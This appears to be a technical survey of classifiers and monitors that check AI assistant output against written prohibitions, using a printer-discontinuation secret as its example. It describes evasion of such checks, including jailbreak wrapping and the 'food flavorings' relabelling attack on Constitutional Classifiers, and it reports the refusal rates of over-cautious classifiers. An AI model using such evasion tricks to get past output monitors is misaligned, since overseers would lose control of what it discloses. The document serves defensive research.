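Most of the evidence on negation comes from search engines, which embed queries and documents separately and return the closest documents. The benchmark *NevIR* (2023) uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", with one query for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time, but a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and always fails. In 2023, models that embed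 queries and documents separately did worse than random.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. Of 16 models that gave each text a single embedding, 15 still scored below 25%. The exception, GritLM-7B, reached 39%. Models that read the query and document together did much better, with a top score of 77%.

Training on negation helps, but it makes the encoder worse at ordinary retrieval. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet with the hedged versions as positives and the negated ones as negatives. The score of "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the restatement rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so a single threshold could now separate them. Accuracy on NevIR rose from 8% to 41%. Using hedged versions as positives suits prohibitions,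 because "The Model K will probably be discontinued" reveals nearly as much as the plain statement. However, the encoder's average score on ordinary retrieval tasks fell from 43 to 36.

The improvement may also not carry over to other kinds of negation. van den Elsen and colleagues trained a single-embedding model on NevIR and raised its score from 11% to about 50%, but the model got no better at questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. Training on those questions did not improve NevIR scores either. An encoder that a printer maker trained on "will not be discontinued" might therefore still mishandle "anything but discontinued".

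Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested two recent embedding models on passages that a language model had edited to support the opposite claim. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the edited version in 56% of pairs, a model from Jina in 52%, and a keyword search method in 69%. For the embedding models, the two scores typically differed by about 0.01. The queries were general topics that did not specify which claim the searcher wanted, so near-equal scores are not necessarily a mistake for a search engine. For a prohibition check, the results confirm that current encoders can place a passage and its opposite very close together.

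### Several examples, boundaries and regions

The simplest way to use more of the information in the embeddings is to represent the rule with several example violations and take the text's highest similarity to any of them. An example about production ending would bring the paraphrase closer, and one about spare parts might catch the hint. This doesn't help with the denial, which is still close to the direct statement.

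Storing allowed sentences as well as forbidden ones works better. *NSFL* (2026) applies this idea to search, ranking documents for a negated query by doubling their similarity to that query and subtracting their similarity to the affirmative one. Both scores come mostly from the shared topic, so the subtraction gives more weight to the difference between them. This raised accuracy on NevIR by 19 to 25 percentage points without any retraining. The printer maker could store the denial next to the forbidden statement and intervene only when a sentence is close to the topic and closer to the forbidden statement than to the denial. To use invented numbers, the paraphrase might score 0.80 against the statement and 0.72 against the denial, which would trigger the check. The denial itself would not trigger it, because it might score 0.95 against the statement and 1.00 against the stored denial. With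 real encoders, the gap between the two scores may be only a hundredth or two.

This amounts to representing the rule as a region. *SpaceVLM* (2025) defines one for image searches that exclude something. A search for a beach without people would accept embeddings within a certain angle of "a beach" and outside a certain angle of "people". For the repaired printer rule, the region could include everything near statements about the end of production, except what is near a refusal to discuss it. But an answer can refuse to discuss the end of production and still hint at it. "I can't discuss whether the Model K will be discontinued, but I'd order spare parts before June" may land in the exempt part because it opens with the permitted sentence. *E-SENS* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in search, where its penalty for an excluded subject cannot distinguish a passing mention from a document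 mainly about that subject.

Another option is to learn a boundary from labelled examples. With a linear boundary, the check multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and intervenes if the total passes a threshold. If all embeddings have the same length, the cosine check is the special case in which the weights are the rule's own embedding. Learned weights can ignore directions that only reflect the topic and emphasise those that reflect negation. Embeddings do seem to contain a direction for negation. In a text encoder built for matching images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" and found a difference about 31% as long as an embedding, pointing in roughly the same direction for different concepts. It attributes the problem to how the similarity score uses the embeddings. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that a single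 embedding used for matching cannot also express a rejection. Both could be right, since a learned boundary doesn't match text against the rule's embedding.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, searched directly for the vector that best separated relevant documents from the rest. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on average. Encoders that produced the vector from the query's text rarely retrieved more than 50%, even after training. On one group of datasets, trained encoders retrieved over 95% for the queries they had trained on but under 25% for new ones.

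For the printer maker, this suggests that a good boundary for one rule probably exists, but an encoder may not find it from the wording of a new rule. It is weaker evidence that a boundary trained on fifty labelled answers would work on a new answer, because Wikum and colleagues used every document's label to fit each separating vector, to find out what was possible. Frias fitted a small linear check combining cosine similarity and word overlap, then tested it on two other sets of sentences. It was right 75% of the time on the project's own set and 53% of the time on a set written in a separate session, which is close to guessing (both figures average the accuracy on changed and faithful sentences).

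Box embeddings give the comparison a direction, so a narrow claim can fall under a broader prohibition without the reverse being true. Each text becomes a box, with a lower and an upper limit in every dimension, and the score is the share of the sentence's box that lies inside the rule's box. In two dimensions, suppose the rule's box is a square with sides of 4 and the sentence's box is a square with sides of 2 inside it. The score is 1. If the sentence has the larger square and the rule the smaller, only 4 of the sentence's 16 units of area lie inside the rule's box, so the score is 0.25. Order embeddings get a similar effect from points, by counting one text as falling under another if its coordinates are at least as large in every dimension. Both methods suit nested categories better than exceptions, because cutting an exception out of a box leaves a shape that a single box can't represent.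 Both also need an encoder that puts each new sentence in the right place.

### Latent Guard

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for matching text against a list of forbidden concepts. It screened prompts for image generators, which often relied on lists of banned words. An operator could add or remove a concept such as "murder" without retraining.

Comparing a prompt's embedding directly with a concept's works badly because the other words in the prompt also affect its embedding. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer that compares the concept's tokens with the prompt's and gives more weight to the relevant ones. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to the last word. The layer then produces an embedding of the prompt specific to that concept, and the system blocks the prompt if this embedding is close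 enough to the concept's own. This approach falls between embedding the rule and text separately and using a model that reads them together.

A language model wrote the training prompts in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Without the harmless prompts in training, a measure of how well the system separated harmful synonyms from safe prompts fell from 0.91 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

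The table gives accuracy for 145 concepts that did not appear in training. Half of the prompts were safe. For the last column, the researchers replaced the concept with odd strings chosen to have nearly the same embedding.

| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Disguised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain similarity (CLIP) | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Plain similarity (BERT) | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
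| Language model asked to judge | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The synonym column is the closest to the printer's paraphrase. In that column, the word list did no better than chance, and plain similarity did only slightly better. The language model in the comparison was small and is now old, so its results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

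Removing half of the concepts from Latent Guard's list reduced its accuracy on a separate set of real prompts from 79% to 60%. This confirms that operators can change what the system blocks by editing the list, but also that it blocks little that isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same data only to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It reached 74% accuracy, below Latent Guard's 79% with the full list.

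The system detects concepts, so a rule has to be reduced to a topic, as in Amazon's Bedrock. The safe prompts in the system's training data don't include the concept, even in a denial or a refusal to discuss it. A version for the printer maker would need training pairs such as "Production of the Model K ends in June" and "I can't discuss whether the Model K will be discontinued", which share a topic although only the first breaks the rule.

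### How much one vector can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit that applies however well developers train an encoder. Take n documents, and require that for every possible group of k of them, some query scores all k above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ. If every embedding has length 1 and consists of d numbers, then

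d ≥ log(number of possible groups) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Two queries that pick out different groups of documents must have embeddings at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere of a given dimension, so the embedding's dimension limits how many groups queries can pick out. For a million documents and 2γ = 0.2, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions to handle every group of 100 documents, and at least 3,296, more than most search engines use, to handle every group of 1,000.

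Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with questions as simple as "Who likes apples?" and two correct documents for each. When searching 50,000 documents, leading embedding models struggled to rank even 20% of the correct ones in their top 100. With only 46 documents, the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the documents and questions at once, answered every question correctly.

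The size of the embeddings cannot be the main reason for these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per embedding were enough for the 46-document version when they adjusted the embeddings directly. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that, for groups of a fixed size, the embedding length needed for nearly the largest possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. Wikum and colleagues' results suggest that the obstacle is learning. After training, one encoder answered LIMIT's training questions perfectly but found only 7% of the correct documents for new questions.

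When the theorem is applied to prohibitions, each rule is a query, each possible output is a document, and the violations are the relevant documents. The limit would matter if a component had to forbid any arbitrary collection of sentences. In Bangachev and colleagues' analysis, the largest possible gap for arbitrary groups of k is about 1/√k, which is 0.01 for a group of 10,000. Real rules are easier because the sentences that break them resemble one another, and one company has only a few dozen rules, so the theorem gives it little reason to worry about the length of its embeddings. The evidence on learning and on negation applies more directly. A check's task is harder than a search engine's in one respect, because it has to decide about each sentence as it comes, while a search engine only needs to put the right documents near the top.

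Using several embeddings for each text, typically one per token, removes some of these limits. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed search tasks in which a single embedding would have to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a set of embeddings grows much more slowly. On LIMIT, a trained multi-embedding model found 99.8% of the correct documents for new questions. But on NevIR, which tests negation, the two multi-embedding models that van den Elsen and colleagues evaluated scored 13% and 20%, both below chance.

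A fast check like this is better suited to choosing which sentences to examine more closely. In the printer example, a threshold of 0.50 clears the advice about the power button and sends the paraphrase and the denial to a slower model, which reads each alongside the rule. Search engines already combine a fast check with a slower model this way. The hint is the most likely to be missed, because advice about spare parts has little in common with the rule's wording and may never reach the slower model. The printer maker can add the hints it thinks of to its stored examples, but others may still be missed.

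## Judging text against the written rule

The slower model takes the rule and a finished text as one input and returns a violation score between 0 and 1, written f(text, rule). It typically computes the score from logits it assigns to each possible verdict, as a language model does to each possible next token. If "violation" gets 2.0 and "compliant" gets 0.5, then f = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82.

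Each layer of such a model revises every token's embedding using the other tokens in the input. When the rule and the answer share an input, the "not" in "The Model K will not be discontinued" can affect how the network matches "discontinued" in the answer with "discontinued" in the rule. An encoder that embeds the answer alone does so without access to any rule. The same few hundred numbers must then serve a rule about the Model K, a rule about tone and a rule about medical advice, and a detail like "not" easily gets lost. This is probably why models that read both texts together did much better on the negation benchmark NevIR. With these models, swapping the text and the rule can also change the score.

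Joint reading takes more computation than comparing separate embeddings. With separate embeddings, checking 1,000 answers against 100 rules takes 1,100 passes through an encoder plus some quick comparisons. Joint reading takes 100,000 passes, one per pair, usually through a larger model. Putting all the rules in one prompt cuts this to 1,000 longer passes but makes each judgement harder. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) split every policy into single rules before using GPT-4o to label their training data, because general-purpose models judge best one rule at a time.

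### Expanding the rule into the things it covers

An early approach asked a language model for examples of what a rule forbids, then steered the text away from them. In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called Cognac to test this. Each task gives a topic and something to avoid within it, such as motor vehicles without cars, or British citizens without politicians. Banning the word "politician" would help little with the second task, since a model can still name a prime minister.

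The tasks come from two public databases. WordNet records which things are kinds of other things, and it supplied 3,073 pairs of topic and constraint. Wikidata, which records facts such as people's occupations and birthplaces, supplied another 540. A program uses the same databases to grade the text, counting a violation if the text contains the name of anything listed under the forbidden category.

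Suppose the rule forbids wine. The guidance method, CognacGen, asks the language model for examples and gets "cabernet", "merlot", "pinot noir" and "pinot gris". It arranges them in a tree, like the one some word filters use, in which "pinot" branches into "noir" and "gris". Before each new token, the software finds the branches that continue from the last token and lowers those tokens' logits. It raises the logits of tokens from a similar tree for the topic:

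new probabilities = softmax(o + α × t − β × c)

Softmax is the usual conversion of logits into probabilities, and o is the list of original logits. The list t contains a 1 for each token on a current topic branch and a 0 for every other token, and c does the same for constraint branches. The numbers α and β set how strongly t and c change the logits. If β is 4, a forbidden token's weight falls by a factor of e^4, about 55. As with the soft ban on "tapestry", the model may still choose the token if its original logit is high enough.

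Chen and colleagues also tried two other methods. One asked the model a yes-or-no question about each candidate ("Is pinot noir a type of wine?"). The other penalised a list of the 40 most likely first tokens of an answer to "What are some examples of wine?". On Wikidata, where most names take several tokens, the tree produced acceptable texts 35.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the token list and 22.8% for the yes-or-no question. On WordNet, the tree and the token list performed almost equally well.

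The table shows the share of texts that stayed on topic and avoided the forbidden category when the models received full written instructions in unfamiliar wordings.

| Model | Parameters | WordNet | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-2 XL with CognacGen | 1.5 billion | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 49.0% | 41.9% |

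On WordNet, guidance cut violations from 74.8% to 22.4%, but the share of on-topic texts also fell, from 86.8% to 54.8%. Even without guidance, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did better. Current models are far stronger than any of these.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's own examples with the complete lists from Wikidata. The share of acceptable texts rose from 35.8% to 73.0%, and violations fell to 0.4%. Gaps in the model's examples therefore accounted for much of the failure. But this test used the same lists to steer the text and to grade it, and a text that described a prime minister without naming them would have passed.

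The printer rule forbids a claim, which is harder to expand than a category of things. A current model asked for examples might list "phased out", "end of life" and "production ends". Together with "discontinued", those phrases would catch the direct statement, the paraphrase and the denial, but they would also wrongly catch the mention, which the repaired rule allows. They would catch the hint only if the list included something like "stock up on spare parts", and then the assistant couldn't give that advice about any printer. It would be more useful to expand the rule into whole statements, such as "Customers will not be able to buy a new Model K after June", and have another model test the answer against each one.

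### Testing for entailment

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three labels: entailed, contradicted (the premise makes the hypothesis false) and neutral (neither). For the printer, the premise is the assistant's answer and the hypothesis is "The Model K printer will be discontinued." Since the repaired rule forbids both stating and denying this, the violation score can be the sum of two probabilities:

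f = P(entailed) + P(contradicted)

| Output | Correct label | Flagged? | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | entailed | yes | violation |
| Paraphrase | entailed | yes | violation |
| Hint | neutral | no | violation |
| Denial | contradicted | yes | violation |
| Mention | neutral | no | allowed |

A perfect entailment model would get four of the five right, including the mention, which cosine checks tend to confuse with the direct statement. If the printer maker preferred the literal reading, it could allow the denial by dropping P(contradicted) from the sum.

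Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, studied cases like the hint. They call an entailment explicit if it follows from the wording, for example through a synonym, and implied if the reader needs a further step, such as knowledge of the world. In one example, a shopper grumbles about having forgotten a bag and asks to buy one, which implies that the shop doesn't give bags away. A large model trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, recognised 96.5% of explicit entailments but only 52.8% of implied ones. Fewer than 4% of the entailments in MNLI are implied. A model trained on a dataset where about 16% are implied recognised 71.4% of implied entailments.

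Havaldar and colleagues then built a dataset of 10,000 premises, each with an implied, an explicit, a neutral and a contradicted hypothesis. Models trained on it learned to recognise implied entailments, including in other datasets. The printer maker would want such a model even for the paraphrase, because it takes a small inference to get from "production ends" to "discontinued".

Even such a model should label the hint neutral, since people buy spare parts for many reasons. The printer maker could use a weaker hypothesis, such as "The Model K may not be on sale for much longer". This would catch more hints, but it would also flag innocent remarks about a temporary shortage.

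The premise also has to include the customer's question. "Yes, in June" entails nothing about printers on its own, but as a reply to "Is the Model K being discontinued?" it reveals that the printer is being discontinued and when. Many premises in the new dataset are short dialogues of this kind, such as one where a person invited to a party replies that they are too tired.

Entailment is best suited to rules against conveying a particular fact. A rule like "Do not give legal advice" forbids a type of act, so there is no fact about the world for the answer to entail. One could use "This text gives legal advice" as the hypothesis, but entailment models don't usually learn to judge statements about the text itself.

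### Giving the policy to a model at run time

Other models take the policy as its author wrote it, including any exceptions. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on 40,000 different policies, each with a simulated conversation. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 examples, half of which have ten or more rules. Llama Guard 3, a model trained on fixed categories of harm, can accept custom categories but had an F1 score of only 13.1% on this test. F1 is high only if a model catches most violations and most of what it flags is a violation.

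In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason in writing about a supplied policy and then label the text. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a result as correct only if the model's labels are right under every policy in the prompt. The models scored 43.6% and 46.3% respectively, slightly above the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of eight independent policies would also score 43%, so a low score can be consistent with high accuracy on each policy.

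OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for nuanced subjects, for developers without enough examples to train a classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than accurate, explainable labels. The technical report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. It also says that OpenAI saves compute with a similar internal model by using small classifiers to choose which content the model checks, and by sometimes running the check in the background while the user receives the answer. Background checking would not protect the printer secret, because the customer could read the answer before the verdict arrives.

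#### Whether the model relies on the policy

A model can score well on these tests while largely ignoring the policy, because much forbidden content looks harmful under any policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) checked for this by deleting only the rule a text had broken, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%, despite its specialised training. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

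The printer maker will want to delete its rule once it announces the end of production. Otherwise, the check will keep stopping the assistant from telling customers news that is already public. Before the announcement, the greater danger is probably that the check lets the paraphrase through. A printer's production schedule doesn't look harmful, so a model that relies on a general sense of harm wouldn't block it.

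Developers have started to train against this shortcut. *SingGuard* (2026) pairs the same content with different rules and recalculates the correct label each time, so a model cannot succeed by judging the content alone. Li and colleagues never used the same list of rules twice in training. They also replaced most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no words. On a version of DynaBench with reordered and deleted rules, their model took 0.9 seconds per text, compared with 7 seconds for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy was 72.2%, barely higher than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

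#### Speed and accuracy

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide, for each policy, whether to write out its reasoning. They compared it with other models on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of its training.

| Model | F1 on new policies | Seconds per check | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6% | 2.3 | 58 |
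| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 88.2% | 7.5 | 669 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2% | 11.6 | 1,069 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7% | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6% | 22.1 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7% | 63.0 | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 26B, general-purpose | 88.8% | 3.9 | 121 |

More reasoning did not reliably improve the verdicts, and the highest reasoning setting made gpt-oss-safeguard much worse. A general-purpose model with no special training for the task scored best, so a printer maker might start with whatever capable model it already uses.

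These policies were probably easier than the printer rule. Kazemi Rad and colleagues derived them from public safety datasets, and Llama Guard 3 scored 73.7% on them, far above its 13.1% on DynaBench. The researchers also tested what users type, while the printer maker needs to check what the assistant writes.

A check with an adjustable threshold needs a score as well as a verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) outputs its risk category as the first token. The software can use that token's probability as the score and stop there, or let the model go on to generate an explanation if someone wants one. Operators can set a separate threshold for each category and add a custom policy to the prompt.

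For the printer, the repaired rule can go into the prompt unchanged. The words "state" and "deny" cover the direct statement, the paraphrase and the denial. The exception covers the mention, and "imply" covers the hint. A capable model should handle the first four. Whether it flags the hint will depend on how broadly it interprets "imply", so the policy should include a few examples of hints and of allowed spare-parts advice. None of these studies reports results for a rule that protects a harmless fact, so the printer maker would have to run its own tests.

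### Training a classifier on examples generated from the rule

A developer can instead work out in advance what the rule covers and train a classifier to apply it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop people from extracting information about weapons of mass destruction. They began with a "constitution", here a list of forbidden and permitted categories of content, not the document that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

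A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers. Software multiplies these examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The developers then fine-tune a smaller language model on the results to make the classifier. The paraphrases give the classifier reworded violations to learn from, and the permitted categories teach it what the rule allows. The finished classifier no longer needs the rule as an input, so f(text, rule) becomes f(text).

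The prototype was hard to break but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then added many more permitted categories, varied the examples further and reset the thresholds. This cut refusals to about 1.7% with the same constitution. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting a larger model to act as the classifier, in one case with 32 examples. This blocked fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and cost more.

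In over 3,000 hours of attacks on the prototype, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten target questions. That result gives the printer maker little assurance, because its secret fits in one short sentence. An attack that revealed a single useful fact would completely defeat the printer rule, even though it would barely have counted in this test.

#### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit a classifier that read answers without their questions. For example, attackers told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. The new design includes an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Reading both would also help the printer maker judge the answer "Yes, in June."

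The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put checks that need less compute in front of it. The lightest is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model as it writes. The model has already calculated those numbers, so a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model adds only about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion. In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

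| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Compute falls about fortyfold relative to the exchange classifier alone. The evidence on security is thinner, because the breach rates come from 13, two, five and one breaches respectively and so can't reliably rank the three newer systems. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design.

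For the printer rule, the forbidden examples would include statements, denials and hints in hundreds of wordings. The permitted ones would include refusals to discuss the subject, assurances that the Model J is staying, and advice to replace a worn part. A classifier trained on these could get all five outputs right if the examples included hints like the one about spare parts. A probe would also need access to the main model's internal numbers, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

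### Training a scorer without labels

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, found a way to label generated examples correctly without judgments from people or a stronger model. They wanted a fast scorer to reward a model during training, but it could also check finished text.

They took instructions with up to five constraints and added the constraints one at a time. For each new constraint, they had a model answer once with it and once without it. They labelled the first answer as satisfying the constraint and the second as breaking it, and trained a scorer g(text, rule) to estimate the probability that a text satisfies the rule. The violation score is then 1 − g. For each pair of answers, the loss is

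loss = −log g(answer with the rule, rule) − log [1 − g(answer without the rule, rule)]

If the scorer gives the first answer a score of 0.8 and the second 0.3, the loss is 0.58. The loss falls towards zero as the first score approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.

The scorer was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a scorer trained on human labels. The first scorer ran about 125 times as fast as a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on sets of four constraints, though the larger model agreed better with human rankings.

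The labels depend on the assumption that an answer written without a constraint will usually break it. This assumption is safe for a constraint like "write in the style of Shakespeare". But the training data also includes prohibitions, such as one against political topics, and most answers avoid politics even when the prompt doesn't prohibit it. The method labels all of those answers as violations.

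Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a prohibition in 10% of answers without the rule and 1% with it, and that the scorer can detect only whether an answer breaks the rule. For each kind of answer, compliant or violating, the score that minimises the loss is the share that came from the group written with the rule. This is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 0.52, for compliant answers and 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 0.09, for violations. The scorer ranks compliant answers above violations, but a threshold set as if the scores were probabilities of compliance would be badly wrong, because a compliant answer scores only 0.52.

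Mistakes in the other group are worse for catching paraphrases. A model told to keep the Model K news secret may avoid "discontinued" but write "Production ends in June". The method labels this answer compliant because the model had the rule in its prompt, so the scorer learns to pass paraphrased violations. The scorer may also learn that phrases like "I can't discuss" indicate compliance, and then pass an answer that refuses but goes on to hint. Ren and colleagues found that their labels agreed closely with human rankings, but that figure pools all types of constraint, so the labels for prohibitions could still be unreliable.

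Of the five printer outputs, such a scorer would probably judge the direct statement and the mention correctly. The paraphrase and the hint might get past it, and the denial might be too rare in either group for the scorer to learn much about it. The printer maker could reduce the errors by putting the internal notice in the prompt and asking about the Model K directly. In the earlier invented example, a model prompted this way disclosed the news 97% of the time, so nearly all the answers written without the rule would be labeled correctly. The printer maker would still need a policy-reading model or a person to find the disguised disclosures among the answers written with the rule, which would reduce the savings.

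### New rules, hints and cost

| Method | New rule at run time? | Hints | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded list | Yes, after generating examples | Only listed wordings | Almost nothing |
| Entailment | Yes, after stating what is forbidden | Often missed without training on implied meaning | One pass per statement |
| Policy-reading model | Yes, as written | Depends on how it interprets "imply" | About 2 to 60 seconds in the AdaGuard tests |
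| Classifier trained on generated examples | No, needs new data and training | Good if the examples include similar ones | Very low with a probe, otherwise one pass |
| Scorer trained without labels | Yes, the rule is an input | May learn to allow them | One short pass per rule |

The best choice depends largely on how long a rule will last and how much text it covers. Anthropic's rules against weapons information are permanent and apply to a great deal of traffic, which justifies the work of generating examples and training a classifier. The printer rule expires when the company announces the news, possibly before anyone could collect and label enough examples. A policy-reading model could enforce it the same day, with a cosine check in front of it to limit delays.

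## Scoring text that is not finished

A check that acts during decoding has to score fragments as well as complete answers. Suppose the assistant has written "The Model K will". It might continue with "be discontinued" or "be supported until 2035", and under the literal reading of the rule only the first is a violation. A scorer for finished text handles this badly because, treating each fragment as a complete answer, it should pass these four words and every longer fragment until the word that gives away the news.

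*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) shows how much worse a scorer can do on unfinished text. The paper compares two ways of training ToRA, a small safety classifier that runs alongside a language model. When trained with labels only at the ends of prompts and responses, ToRA caught 19.9% of unsafe responses as it read them token by token. Adding labels at 128 more positions inside each response raised this to 83.5%. Both figures use a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe responses. The F1 score on complete responses was near 81.5% either way, so a printer maker who tested only finished answers would not notice the problem.

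### The quantity to estimate

The check needs the probability that the completed text will violate the rule, given the prefix and the way this particular model tends to continue it. Call this V(prefix):

V(prefix) = sum over all continuations c of P(c | prefix) × J(prefix + c)

Here P is the probability that the model writes continuation c, and J is 1 if the completed text breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines the same quantity for unsafe responses. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a version in which J can take any value between 0 and 1.

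There are far too many continuations to add up, but the software can sample some and average the verdicts. Suppose it finishes "The Model K will" 20 times, with these invented results:

| Continuation | Times sampled | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| "be discontinued in June." | 5 | violation |
| "no longer be made after June." | 2 | violation |
| "be supported until 2035." | 6 | allowed |
| "print on both sides of the page." | 4 | allowed |
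| "need a new cartridge soon." | 3 | allowed |

Seven of the 20 continuations break the rule, so V is about 0.35, with a standard error of 0.11. If the next word is "be", V rises to 0.45, because five of the 11 continuations that start with "be" break the rule. V rises to 1 after "no" and falls to 0 after "print" or "need". The average of these values, weighted by how often each word came next, is again 0.35.

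Ahmed and colleagues' method needs these numbers to multiply each token's probability by the chance of an acceptable ending, which is 1 − V. With exact values at every step, this would produce the same mix of answers as sampling whole answers and discarding the violations.

V depends on the conversation as well as the words. If the system prompt contains an internal notice about the end of production, the words "The Model K will" are risky. Without the notice, the assistant has no secret to reveal, and the same words are nearly harmless. A printer maker that changes its model or its system prompt may need to adjust an estimator that worked before.

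Sampling also takes too much computation to run on every answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, completing every prefix 20 times would take about 99,000 extra tokens. Twenty samples also often miss a small risk. If V is 0.02, none of the 20 completions will violate the prohibition about two times in three. In practice, developers need a faster estimator, which they can train on samples like these.

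### What a monitor for code can guarantee

Program generators avoid probabilities by checking whether any valid completion exists. *ChopChop* illustrates this with the task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2". The monitor rejects "+" as the next token, because that would fix 2 as one of the numbers, and 2 is even. It accepts another "2", because "1+22" can still become "1+221", which adds up to 222.

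To decide this, the software builds a finite description of every program that the prefix could become, removes the programs that break the rule, and checks whether any remain. The set is usually infinite, but its structure repeats (a sum can contain another sum), so a description that refers back to itself can cover all of it.

*ChopChop* also enforces type safety in TypeScript, which prevents errors such as assigning text to a variable meant for numbers. With CodeLlama-13B, 319 of 360 programs compiled, up from 259. Checking added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token, while the model took about 81.

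*AGDecode* deals with errors that depend on what values a program's variables might hold. Its example is an unfinished function in the language C:

`void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The function requests memory and stores a number there without checking that the request succeeded. It also divides 16 by `num`, which might be zero. Later code can't repair either fault, because the program would already have run this line, so the monitor has to reject the unsafe token when the model proposes it, unless earlier code has ruled out the danger. In one test, a model's program began with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the array `arr` has no valid address. The monitor accepted a later read from the array. With the assertion deleted, the monitor rejected the bracket that began the read.

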